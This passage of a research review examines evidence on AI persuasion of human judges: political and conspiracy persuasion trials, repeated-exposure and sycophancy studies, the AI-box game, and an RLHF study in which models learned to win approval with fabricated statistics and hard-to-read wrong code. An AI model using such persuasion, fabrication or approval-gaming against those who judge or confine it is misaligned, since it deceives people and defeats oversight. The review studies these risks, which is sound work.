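In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models used one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Giving people facts and evidence was the most effective strategy. It moved attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

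In that study, each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. At that rate, leaving out 25 claims should have reduced the restricted AI's effect by 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that each additional claim adds less than the one before.

Information about the participant helped the models surprisingly little. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also age, gender and political views. On average this added 0.4 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results suggest that the theoretical gain from telling each member of a committee a different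 story may be small, and that an AI could be persuasive without detailed information about each member.

Argyle and colleagues found no clear persuasive benefit from interaction, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Single messages can still be persuasive. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), those written by GPT-4 were at least as persuasive overall as those written by political consultants.

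### Choosing each reply for its effect

The 2025 study also directly tested the effect of selecting replies for persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chat model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one with the largest predicted effect.

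With open-source models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points on average. A small model with 8 billion parameters went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For models from the large developers, the average gain was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their possible replies at each turn were too similar for the choice to matter.

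Among the open-source models, selection also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had asked for false claims. The reward model predicted only persuasion, so accuracy improved a reply's score only if it made the reply more persuasive. This is a small-scale example of Goodhart's law, with a choice among 12 replies instead of ten thousand transport plans. The experiment doesn't show how the loss of accuracy would grow with more options to choose from.

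Other ways of making a model more persuasive caused larger drops in accuracy. When the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move attitudes by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30 per cent of the claims made under these conditions were inaccurate.

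### When the claims are false

In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants hardly noticed inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and just as strongly with the feeling of having learned a lot.

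In the 2025 study, instructing one model to use made-up information slightly increased its share of false claims but did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, one of the study's authors, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." False claims seem to persuade mainly by adding to the number of claims the model makes.

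A quiz can show whether persuasion leaves people with worse judgements, which these experiments can't do because opinions on policy rarely have a right answer. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) gave 888 people ten two-choice questions. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The human persuaders could earn money by persuading, and the most accurate quiz takers received £10 bonuses, so following bad advice could cost quiz takers money.

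| Partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who worked alone got 70.2 per cent right. Honest advice from Claude raised accuracy by about 12 points, and deceptive advice lowered it by about 15, to little better than chance. In a second experiment, honest advice from DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy by 8.3 points, and deceptive advice lowered it by 17.5.

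Claude also made people more confident. Quiz takers who worked alone were on average 66.5 per cent confident in their answers, and those who chatted with Claude were 78.9 per cent confident. But the second group was no more accurate overall. It received good and bad advice in roughly equal amounts, and its accuracy averaged about 69 per cent. If councillors react in the same way, a committee's confidence after a long session with the AI is weak evidence that its decision is right.

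Knowing that their partner was an AI did not protect people, since 91 per cent of those who chatted with Claude recognised that it was an AI. Experience helped more, as Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about 1 point with each question. People became less willing to follow its wrong advice but followed its right advice as much as before. Those who had resisted one of its attempts to mislead them were also harder to persuade afterwards.

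This appears to conflict with the correlation of 0.05. The results probably differ because quiz takers knew some of the answers, so they could tell when Claude was arguing confidently for a wrong one. Someone who hears 37 claims about British policy in a quarter of an hour may not know enough to judge most of them.

### Conspiracy theories and candidates

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with an AI could durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, extended this work to theories about events still in progress. The AI in the 2024 trial argued against the theories, so the trial could not show what an AI would achieve by arguing for them, or whether AI persuasion favours the truth.

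*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories as false.

In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed lowered belief in a theory by 12.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100 when it argued against the theory, and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. The standard version of GPT-4o gave similar results in the second experiment. Large shifts towards the truth were more common than large shifts away from it. When the AI without safeguards argued against the theory, 16 per cent of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent when it argued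 in favour.

People found the AI that promoted the theory more collaborative than the one that argued against it. They also rated its arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information and considered it no more biased. If the inspection criteria include a judge's impression of the adviser, that impression would have favoured the AI that misled people.

A second conversation was enough to undo the effect. The researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and another AI rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. This correction required someone who knew that the AI had deceived people and which claims were false, and a committee may have nobody who knows either.

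In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted a theory, 5.9 per cent of its claims were clearly false, compared with 22.8 per cent without the instruction. It raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, but lowered belief about as effectively as before. One newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

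This result complicates the idea that making more claims makes an AI more persuasive. Averaged over both directions, the AI made 12.6 checkable claims relevant to the theory per conversation without the instruction and 12.0 with it, yet it lost more than half its effect. One explanation is that both sides of a policy debate have plenty of true facts, whereas an AI promoting a false theory soon has to invent some. A rule against false statements, if anyone can enforce it, may therefore protect a committee better against a plainly false claim about the ground than against a one-sided case for trams.

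The remaining 4.6 points are the increase in belief that the AI produced with mostly accurate claims, even though the theories were mostly false.

Private beliefs also changed more readily than what people would say in public. When participants wrote mock social media posts, the AI that argued against the theory had a large effect on what they wrote, but the one that promoted it had little. Councillors vote in public, so their votes may change less than their private opinions of a plan.

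In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) report similar trials on the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed candidate preferences by more than traditional video advertisements usually do. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so a warning alone did not make them immune. In a commentary quoted there, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai say such persuasion can spread inaccuracies unevenly even when the models are explicitly told to be truthful.

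### What remains after several months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies 5 to 10 months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

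The AI was therefore still 1.5 points ahead of the human persuaders, but only about a seventh of its original effect remained. When people from the fourth experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI no longer donated a detectably larger share than anyone else. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, and people who answer a second survey may differ from those who don't. The AI's lead in changing attitudes remained after the researchers corrected for such differences.

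More of the effect remains over shorter periods. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect was still there after one month. According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, roughly a third of the effect on candidate preferences remained after more than a month.

This fading doesn't protect councillors who vote at the end of a session with the AI, unless someone reopens the decision later. Waiting a month before the vote might remove more than half of the effect, provided the AI doesn't argue its case again in the meantime.

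### Reasons for scepticism

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much harder to fool than popular accounts suggest. In his view, they have epistemic vigilance, a set of mental habits for deciding whom and what to believe. They check whether a claim fits what they already know, whether the argument for it is good, and whether the speaker is competent and honest. If a claim fails these checks, they tend to keep their old opinion.

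Some of the evidence fits this well. Quiz takers became wary of Claude's wrong answers but kept accepting its right ones. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of misconceptions about economics when they perceived it as politically biased. People also gave up conspiracy theories when they heard good evidence against them.

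People's failure to notice false claims doesn't refute Mercier, but it shows that vigilance gives little protection when they have nothing to check a claim against. A made-up statistic about tram accidents can fit what a councillor already knows, support a sensible argument and come from a source that has been right so far. She could apply every check Mercier describes and still be wrong. Her mistake would be reasonable, since most people have to accept most facts on someone else's word.

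Political scientists have another reason for doubt, because campaigns rarely change many minds. In 59 randomised experiments published in 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck found that political advertisements had small effects regardless of context, message, sender or audience. Rand told Scientific American that the AI trials go against the prevailing view that political opinions are very hard to change.

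The two sets of results are compatible. An advertisement is usually over in seconds, and most people give it little attention. The participants in the AI trials were paid volunteers who read and answered arguments for about a quarter of an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that such conversations would be hard to arrange outside a paid survey, and that the number of people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is.

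This is a strong argument against expecting dramatic effects in elections. It is much weaker for an approval scheme, which requires the judge to give the proposal sustained attention. A voter can stop talking to a chatbot at any time, but considering the AI's case for the tunnel is part of a councillor's job. Voters also usually hear from the other side, while a committee may hear only from the proposer unless someone arranges for an opponent.

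A third doubt is that the volunteers had little at stake and may have agreed out of politeness or because they guessed what the researchers wanted. Politeness can't easily explain why the effect was still measurable after five to ten months, or why people gave up part of a bonus. In the quiz, people had money to gain from ignoring bad advice, but they still followed it often enough to do 15 points worse. The AI's lead over human persuaders also appeared in people's first session, so it wasn't confined to regular survey takers. It held in 45 of 49 subgroups and ranged only from 5.4 to 7.0 points depending on how much people already knew about the issue.

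But the stakes were still low. No one lost more than a chance of £10 or part of a £1 bonus, and changing one's mind in an anonymous chat has no social consequences. Liu and colleagues point out that this removes some of people's usual reasons for keeping their beliefs. A councillor who has campaigned against the tunnel for three years would have to explain to her voters why she had changed her mind.

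### From survey volunteers to a technical review

These effect sizes can't be carried over to an expert reviewing a technical plan. The 13.9-point shift was in average agreement, not in the share of plans that pass or the rate of false approval. Someone who changes her mind about a policy after hearing 37 claims, most of them true, may now hold the opinion she would hold if fully informed. The policy trials had no fully informed group to test this against.

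The AI's advantage in speed probably matters less in a review that lasts two months. In a 14-minute chat, a human debater who needs a minute and a half for each message runs out of time, and the other person has little time to think of objections. A reviewer with weeks can read both the human's case and the AI's, look things up and come back with questions. Speed would matter again in a live hearing, where the AI could answer a resident's one prepared objection at once with a dozen facts.

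The volume of claims is more likely to remain a problem. Random checks are unlikely to find one false claim about the ground. If the plan and the AI's answers contain 400 claims, checking 20 of them finds it 5 per cent of the time. Experts would do better because they know where to look, but only within their own fields. A geologist may spot the error about the ground at once, but be no better than a survey volunteer at spotting an error in how the AI describes passengers choosing between a bus and a tram.

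An accurate but one-sided argument probably persuades experts too, at least on matters they can't investigate. GPT-4o raised belief in false theories using mostly accurate claims, and checking each claim would not have revealed what it had left out. The size of the effect might be very different for experts, since they are more likely to know what is missing.

The quiz takers grew warier, and so may someone who approves an AI agent's actions all day and soon sees some of them go wrong. This effect is unlikely to help a committee that approves one tunnel plan and learns six years later what the tunnel costs.

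The quiz most resembles an approval decision, because people had to accept or reject advice that was either right or wrong, and could lose money by choosing badly. But its rules banned web searches and AI tools, whereas a competent reviewer would start by looking things up.

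## Influence over weeks: repeated-exposure trials and case histories

In the persuasion trials, people usually talked to an AI once, for about 15 minutes. A planning officer who works with the same system every day may have several hundred conversations with it in a year. Small shifts from each conversation might add up to a large one. Or the effects might fade between conversations, while the officer gets used to the AI's arguments and learns where it makes mistakes.

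Repeated conversations could produce a large total shift or a much smaller one, depending on how quickly the effect fades and whether later conversations have less effect. Suppose one conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40 per cent of any shift remains a month later, which is roughly what the 2025 persuasion study found for GPT-4o. With monthly conversations, the total shift levels off at 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. With weekly ones, about 80 per cent of the shift remains at the next conversation, and the total levels off near 49 points. But if each conversation moves the person only half as far as the one before, the total can never pass 20 points, even if nothing fades.

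Some effects last long enough for weekly conversations to build on them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a short talk with a chatbot changed people's moral judgements for at least two weeks. In *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), GPT-3.5 argued with people about legal kidney markets and free trade. Most of the shifts in opinion remained after a week, but in later checks, at up to 18 weeks, only arguments told as stories still had an effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found a small remaining effect from a single conversation after 5 to 10 months.

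It is less clear that repetition adds much. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that one message tailored to the person achieved an estimated 79 per cent of the reduction in conspiracy belief that a whole dialogue did. In the long debates studied in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people changed their stance less often as the conversation went on, and mostly kept the same stance from the 21st turn. But conversations on different days differ from turns in one sitting, because the AI can bring new facts and the person has had time to forget the old objections.

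### Learning a biased system's errors

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a clear effect of repetition on how people judge emotions. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder and half were happier, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65 per cent of new sets.

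The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it learned to read the faces and reproduced the tilt without enlarging it. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, the faces didn't help it predict the answers, so it gave the more common answer, "more sad", every time. An AI that learns from a committee's votes could do something similar. If the votes look almost random but lean slightly towards plans with tunnels, the AI may propose a tunnel every time.

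A new group of 50 people judged 300 sets of faces in six blocks. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's answer and could then change theirs. Among their initial answers, given before they saw the classifier's answer for that set, the share of "more sad" answers rose from 50.7 per cent in the first block to 61.4 per cent in the last. That is roughly three quarters of the way to the classifier's own rate.

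People paired with another person showed no such rise. Human partners were less biased than the classifier, but people's beliefs about their partner also mattered. When Glickman and Sharot told people that the classifier's answers came from a human, the share reached only 55.3 per cent. When they told people that human answers came from an AI, the share rose from 49.0 to 54.6 per cent.

In another task, people estimated what share of a cloud of moving dots was heading right. An algorithm that overestimated this share by 25 points on average raised people's own estimates by about 5 points, and this effect grew with practice. An accurate algorithm improved their estimates. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had changed their estimates by the same amount. A councillor who reads inflated passenger forecasts every week might likewise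 start to overestimate passenger numbers herself, without knowing why.

AI output can shift people's judgments without giving them advice. Glickman and Sharot showed people pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of which showed white men. People picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32 per cent of line-ups before seeing the pictures and 38 per cent afterwards. People who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

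These results seem to conflict with the quiz experiment, in which people grew warier of Claude's bad advice with each question. But the quiz takers knew some of the answers, while someone who sees twelve faces for half a second has almost nothing to compare the AI's answer with. Repetition may make people warier when they can catch mistakes and more biased when they can't, which would explain both results, though neither experiment tested it. If so, the transport committee could grow more biased too, because it won't learn for years whether a passenger forecast was right. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the bias lasts once people stop working with the AI.

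### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A writing assistant can influence people without arguing with them, by shaping the arguments they write themselves. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. These participants' posts leaned towards that side, as judged by 500 other people, and so did their answers to an attitude survey afterwards.

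*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments, with 2,582 people, that used biased autocomplete suggestions. The writers' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for felons among the topics. Neither a warning before the task nor a debriefing after it reduced the shift.

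Most AI agents and office programs now draft text, so biased writing help may influence people more often than open debate does. An officer who writes the committee's reports with a biased assistant may come to hold the positions she has signed, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments defended choices they had never made. But the surveys came straight after the writing task, so they don't show whether a year of drafting would strengthen the effect or whether people would learn to ignore the suggestions.

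### Trials that lasted for weeks

The longer trials have mostly measured how people feel about the AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made versions of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, that ranged from warm and companionable to cold and formal. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, and participants talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

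In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Developers usually train models on ratings of single conversations, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that such ratings overestimate how much people will like a warm AI in the long run.

Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. People became sadder when the conversations ended, and their sadness increased faster with the warm versions, although most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Reliance on the AI, which included acting on its advice, also depended on the topic. People who discussed personal problems relied on it more than people who discussed British policy, and the gap widened from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. So a judge can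 come to like an AI's manner less and still depend on it more.

After four weeks, people who had talked to a warm version of the AI were 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious than those who had talked to a cold one. In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and the difference was 0.9 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This comparison does not establish that repetition caused the larger difference, because the people with one conversation answered a month after it, when any effect had had time to fade, while the others had only just finished talking to the AI. The researchers also did not assign people to the two trials at random.

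*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 participants. Americans discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging AI, while a control group had no AI. The paper defines sycophancy as actively affirming the user's views and reasoning.

Feeling understood by the AI was the only measure that rose from session to session. In Kirk's trial this feeling declined, so the result may depend on the AI or the schedule. People did not become more certain of their views over the three weeks, and those with the sycophantic AI were no more certain than those with the neutral one. This counts against the idea that weeks of agreement from an AI steadily make people more certain of their opinions.

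The sycophantic AI did affect whom people wanted to ask for advice. Compared with the neutral AI, it narrowed the gap between how inclined they were to ask friends and family and how inclined they were to ask the AI by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect appeared early and stayed about the same size. The study didn't test whether it carries over from personal problems to technical ones, but if it does, a councillor might ask the AI about the tunnel instead of phoning an engineer. She might also make the mistake of choosing a sycophantic AI. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try all three styles, 55 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and found it easy to talk to.

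*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages, but it measured outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence, not people's beliefs about the questions they discussed.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing repeated persuasion by the same AI. Italian adults had four weekly conversations with one AI model about climate change, anxiety over mathematics or health misinformation. After each conversation, they rated how far it had changed their opinion. The AI had instructions to point out fallacies in people's arguments and keep them on the subject, but not to win them over to a particular conclusion. Everyone talked to an AI, so the study can't show how much opinions would have changed without one, and people are not always good at judging how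 much their own opinions have changed.

The trial also lost most of its participants. Of 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four conversations, and 770 remained after quality checks. Those who enjoyed the conversations, or found them convincing, may have been more likely to continue. If so, the data overstate the effect of a month of conversations on an ordinary person. The results also may not apply to a committee member, who has to stay to the end.

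### Recruits to the Unification Church

Religious movements have more experience than AI researchers in trying to change people's beliefs over days and weeks. In the 1970s, critics of the Unification Church, whose members were known as Moonies, claimed that it brainwashed people at its residential workshops. If that were true, a persuader with enough time and attention might be able to convert almost anyone.

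The sociologist Eileen Barker had unusually good access to the church. BRIN, a British source of religious statistics, lists questionnaires from 224 members, 217 workshop attenders and 1,621 applicants in 1978 and 1979. Barker (2011) recalls that she insisted on independent funding and a complete membership list, so that she could select interviewees at random. She also gave questionnaires to control groups and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time.

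Most people who went to a workshop did not join. According to a 1984 review of *The Making of a Moonie* in The Spectator, 10 per cent of those who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4 per cent were full-time members two years later. According to a passage quoted in Wikipedia's article on the book, fewer than 25 per cent joined for more than a week, and 5 per cent were still full-time members after a year. The same passage puts the share of all visitors to a centre who were still in the movement two years later at fewer than one in 200. The share who stayed is therefore much lower when counted from the first visit than from the workshop.

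*Psychological induction into the large-group*, a psychiatric study, followed people through 21-day workshops. After the first two days, 71 per cent left, and 9 per cent of the original group eventually joined. Those who stayed already felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left. Nearly one in three of those who stayed went on to join, so ignoring this selection and counting only them would make the workshops look about three times as effective as they were.

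Those who joined also had weaker personal ties outside the church than those who dropped out later. Friends and relatives may have raised objections that the workshop did not, though people with few ties may instead have had more to gain from joining. If outside ties protect people, even the small shift from friends to AI that Ibrahim and colleagues measured could matter over time.

These figures are strong evidence against the claim that anyone can be converted, at least by these methods. The attenders had volunteered, and recruiters had their full attention for a whole weekend, yet nine in ten went home and did not come back for long. But the 4 per cent figure doesn't show how often an AI could win a false approval, because a full-time member gives up a job and much of ordinary life, while a councillor only has to vote for a tunnel. Attenders could also leave when they'd had enough, which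 a councillor usually can't do. A better persuader might also have kept more of the attenders.

Recruiters can succeed with even a low success rate, because they can invite thousands of people and keep those who respond. An AI that proposes a plan has to convince the particular people judging it. If 4 per cent of people were open to a certain kind of persuasion and the city picked its seven councillors at random, there would be a 25 per cent chance that at least one councillor was open to it, and a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that a majority were. These odds would offer no protection if the AI could influence who was picked.

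### Delusions during long chatbot use

Reports of users who became delusional during long periods of chatbot use describe far larger changes than any of the trials measured. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm AI had no detectable effect on emotional or social health in their sample of the general population, but they take recent reports of mental-health crises as a sign that vulnerable users can be seriously harmed.

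This could happen if a user suggests that a coincidence was a message, the AI agrees, the user builds on the idea, and the AI agrees again. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites Glickman and Sharot's experiments as evidence for feedback loops in which AI output shapes judgement over time. In those experiments, healthy people became slightly worse at judging faces or dots, which is a much smaller change than developing a delusion.

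Case reports alone can't show how often chatbots cause delusions, because nobody knows how many similar people used them without harm. Suppose 100 million adults use chatbots, and 2 in 10,000 of them would develop a psychotic illness in any given year even without chatbots. That makes 20,000 new patients a year among chatbot users. Some of them would talk to a chatbot at length while becoming ill, perhaps because they were sleeping badly or had withdrawn from other people. So when a case report describes a patient who did this, the chatbot might have caused the illness, made it worse, or only recorded it.

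Full transcripts would help, because they show whether the user or the AI first raised the false belief and what the AI did when the user had doubts. But the transcripts that become public are probably among the most extreme, and they rarely start before the person became vulnerable. Researchers could get a better estimate by following heavy and light users with similar medical histories and comparing how many in each group fall ill.

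The typical case also differs from an approval scheme because the AI goes along with the user's idea instead of promoting its own. But an AI could do both. For example, if a councillor believes that trams always pay for themselves, the AI could agree for weeks and then propose a plan that depends on that belief.

### Talking a gatekeeper into opening the box

In the AI-box game, one person plays an AI confined to a computer, and another plays the gatekeeper who can release it. They communicate only by text, usually for two hours or more. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets the AI out, but tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words doesn't count. The gatekeeper can win by saying no until time runs out.

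Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, invented the AI-box game to answer people who thought they could never be persuaded to release an AI. He won his first two games, according to the web page *AI-Box Experiment*. People then offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them too. By his own account, quoted in the wiki article *AI-box experiment*, he played three more games, won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

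Later players had mixed results. A player called Tuxedage lost his first attempt, reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, and then lost two more games. One of those last two games lasted two and a half hours and about 13,000 words, and a win would have sent $750 to the research institute MIRI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes the defeat of a gatekeeper who played to win against someone they lived with. In a game lessdazed played for points on a web forum, the AI stayed in the box.

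*i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* describes another game that the AI player lost. The gatekeeper never released the AI, but did give it access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and to live video from people's phones, and allowed it to release nanobots into the atmosphere. A judge who firmly refuses one large request may grant a series of smaller ones that add up to the same thing.

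The AI player won six of these 13 games, but that isn't a reliable success rate. The players volunteered, chose their opponents and knew that no real AI would escape. People may also be more likely to write about a surprising win than about a loss. Under the usual rules, players publish only the result, so outsiders can't tell whether a gatekeeper yielded to a good argument, to emotional pressure or to the thought that a win for the AI would make people take the danger more seriously.

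If the reports are honest, a person can sometimes talk a determined opponent into saying yes within a few hours, even though the opponent only has to keep saying no. The reports also show that determined opponents can hold out, even against players who have won before.

### A month of argument for one conclusion

None of these studies had an AI argue for a single conclusion over several weeks and then compared its listeners' beliefs with a control group's, so the evidence on slow argument is indirect. It makes a gradual, unnoticed drift in judgement plausible, especially on questions where the person judging never finds out who was right. It gives little reason to think that ordinary people who can walk away and who still talk to others will come to believe whatever they hear argued for long enough.

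The change that would matter most to the transport committee is a change in the standards by which councillors judge the plan. Even the studies of opinion did not measure this, only how far people moved towards a position. If an AI changed the councillors' standards first, as in the example of the outer bus routes, a survey on closing those routes might show no movement until the last week.

A trial could test whether influence accumulates over weeks. Before meeting the AI, officials would write down what a good transport plan must do. One group would then hear the AI's whole case in a single day, another would hear the same case in twelve sessions over a month, and a third would spend those sessions on an unrelated subject. Measuring opinions just before each session, as well as after it, would separate lasting change from the effect of having just heard a good argument. Agreement with the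 AI before each session should keep rising if influence accumulates, and level off or fall if it fades or people grow wary.

At the end, the officials would judge the plan twice, once by their current standards and once by the list they wrote at the start. If the plan passed only by their current standards, that would show the AI had changed their criteria. To tell whether it had misled them or taught them something, the researchers would need another group that heard the AI's case along with the best replies to it. They would also have to keep nearly everyone to the end, because a result from the third who stayed would be weak evidence about a committee whose members can't leave.

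## Experiments in which people judge work done by AI

In some experiments, people judge whether an AI's answer or program is correct, and the researchers already know whether it is. The researchers can therefore count false approvals directly, whereas persuasion trials can show that opinions changed but rarely whether they changed in the right direction. This makes these experiments the closest thing to a test of an approval scheme. However, the judges have only a few dollars at stake and decide within minutes.

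### How researchers put the judge at a disadvantage

Many experiments use a design called sandwiching, in which the AI knows more than the judge, and experts with more knowledge or more time supply the correct answers. The judge can't easily find the right answer alone, so the AI's influence matters, and researchers can count the judge's mistakes by checking against the experts' answers. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, credit the design to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra and used a variant in which skilled human debaters stood in for a powerful AI.

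The researchers created a gap in knowledge by letting the debaters, but not the judge, read the story in question. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages, and concerned science-fiction stories about 28,000 characters long. The researchers used only questions that most people had got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story, and that everyone had got right with unlimited time. General knowledge was little help because the stories are fiction. In 91 per cent of debates, the judge began by giving each of the two possible answers a probability between 45 and 55 per cent.

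A time limit can have a similar effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), judges could see the passage but had only three minutes to decide. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which take most people about 15 minutes to read. In a second task, judges had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a difficult programming problem. They could run the program and write their own tests, while the researchers used an average of 34 tests per problem to establish whether it worked.

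The transport committee could face all of these gaps at once. It might never see the ground survey, have too little time to read the appendices, and be unable to understand the traffic model's code.

### A model trained to win approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chat model to give answers that a reward model predicts people will rate highly. An answer's correctness affects training only to the extent that raters notice it.

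Wen and colleagues trained two small 7-billion-parameter models this way. The model for the story questions had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. They trained one version of it with a reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots.

For the programming task, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. People in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This method imitated human judges fairly well. Its verdicts correlated at 0.59 with people's verdicts, which correlated at 0.63 with each other.

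People then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and ten engineering and computer science students who knew Python.

| | Stories, reward from similar verdicts | Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
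| Change in correctness | little or none | little or none | little or none |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row gives the rate of false approval on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. It rose by 18 to 24 points. In the first column, the judges were wrong more than half the time after training on a choice between two answers, which is worse than chance.

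The judges' comments and the outputs suggest why. Before the training, the model often made its mistakes obvious, for example by defending answer A at the start of an argument and answer B at the end. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and its invented evidence looked more relevant. One judge agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so judges relied more on their own tests. Some of these programs passed every test a judge wrote, even though they failed more of the researchers' tests than the earlier versions had.

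The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Nor do a few gullible people, since the error rate rose for 71 to 90 per cent of judges, depending on the task and the reward. When the researchers rewarded a model for actual correctness instead, it became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

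### A dispute about what caused the false approvals

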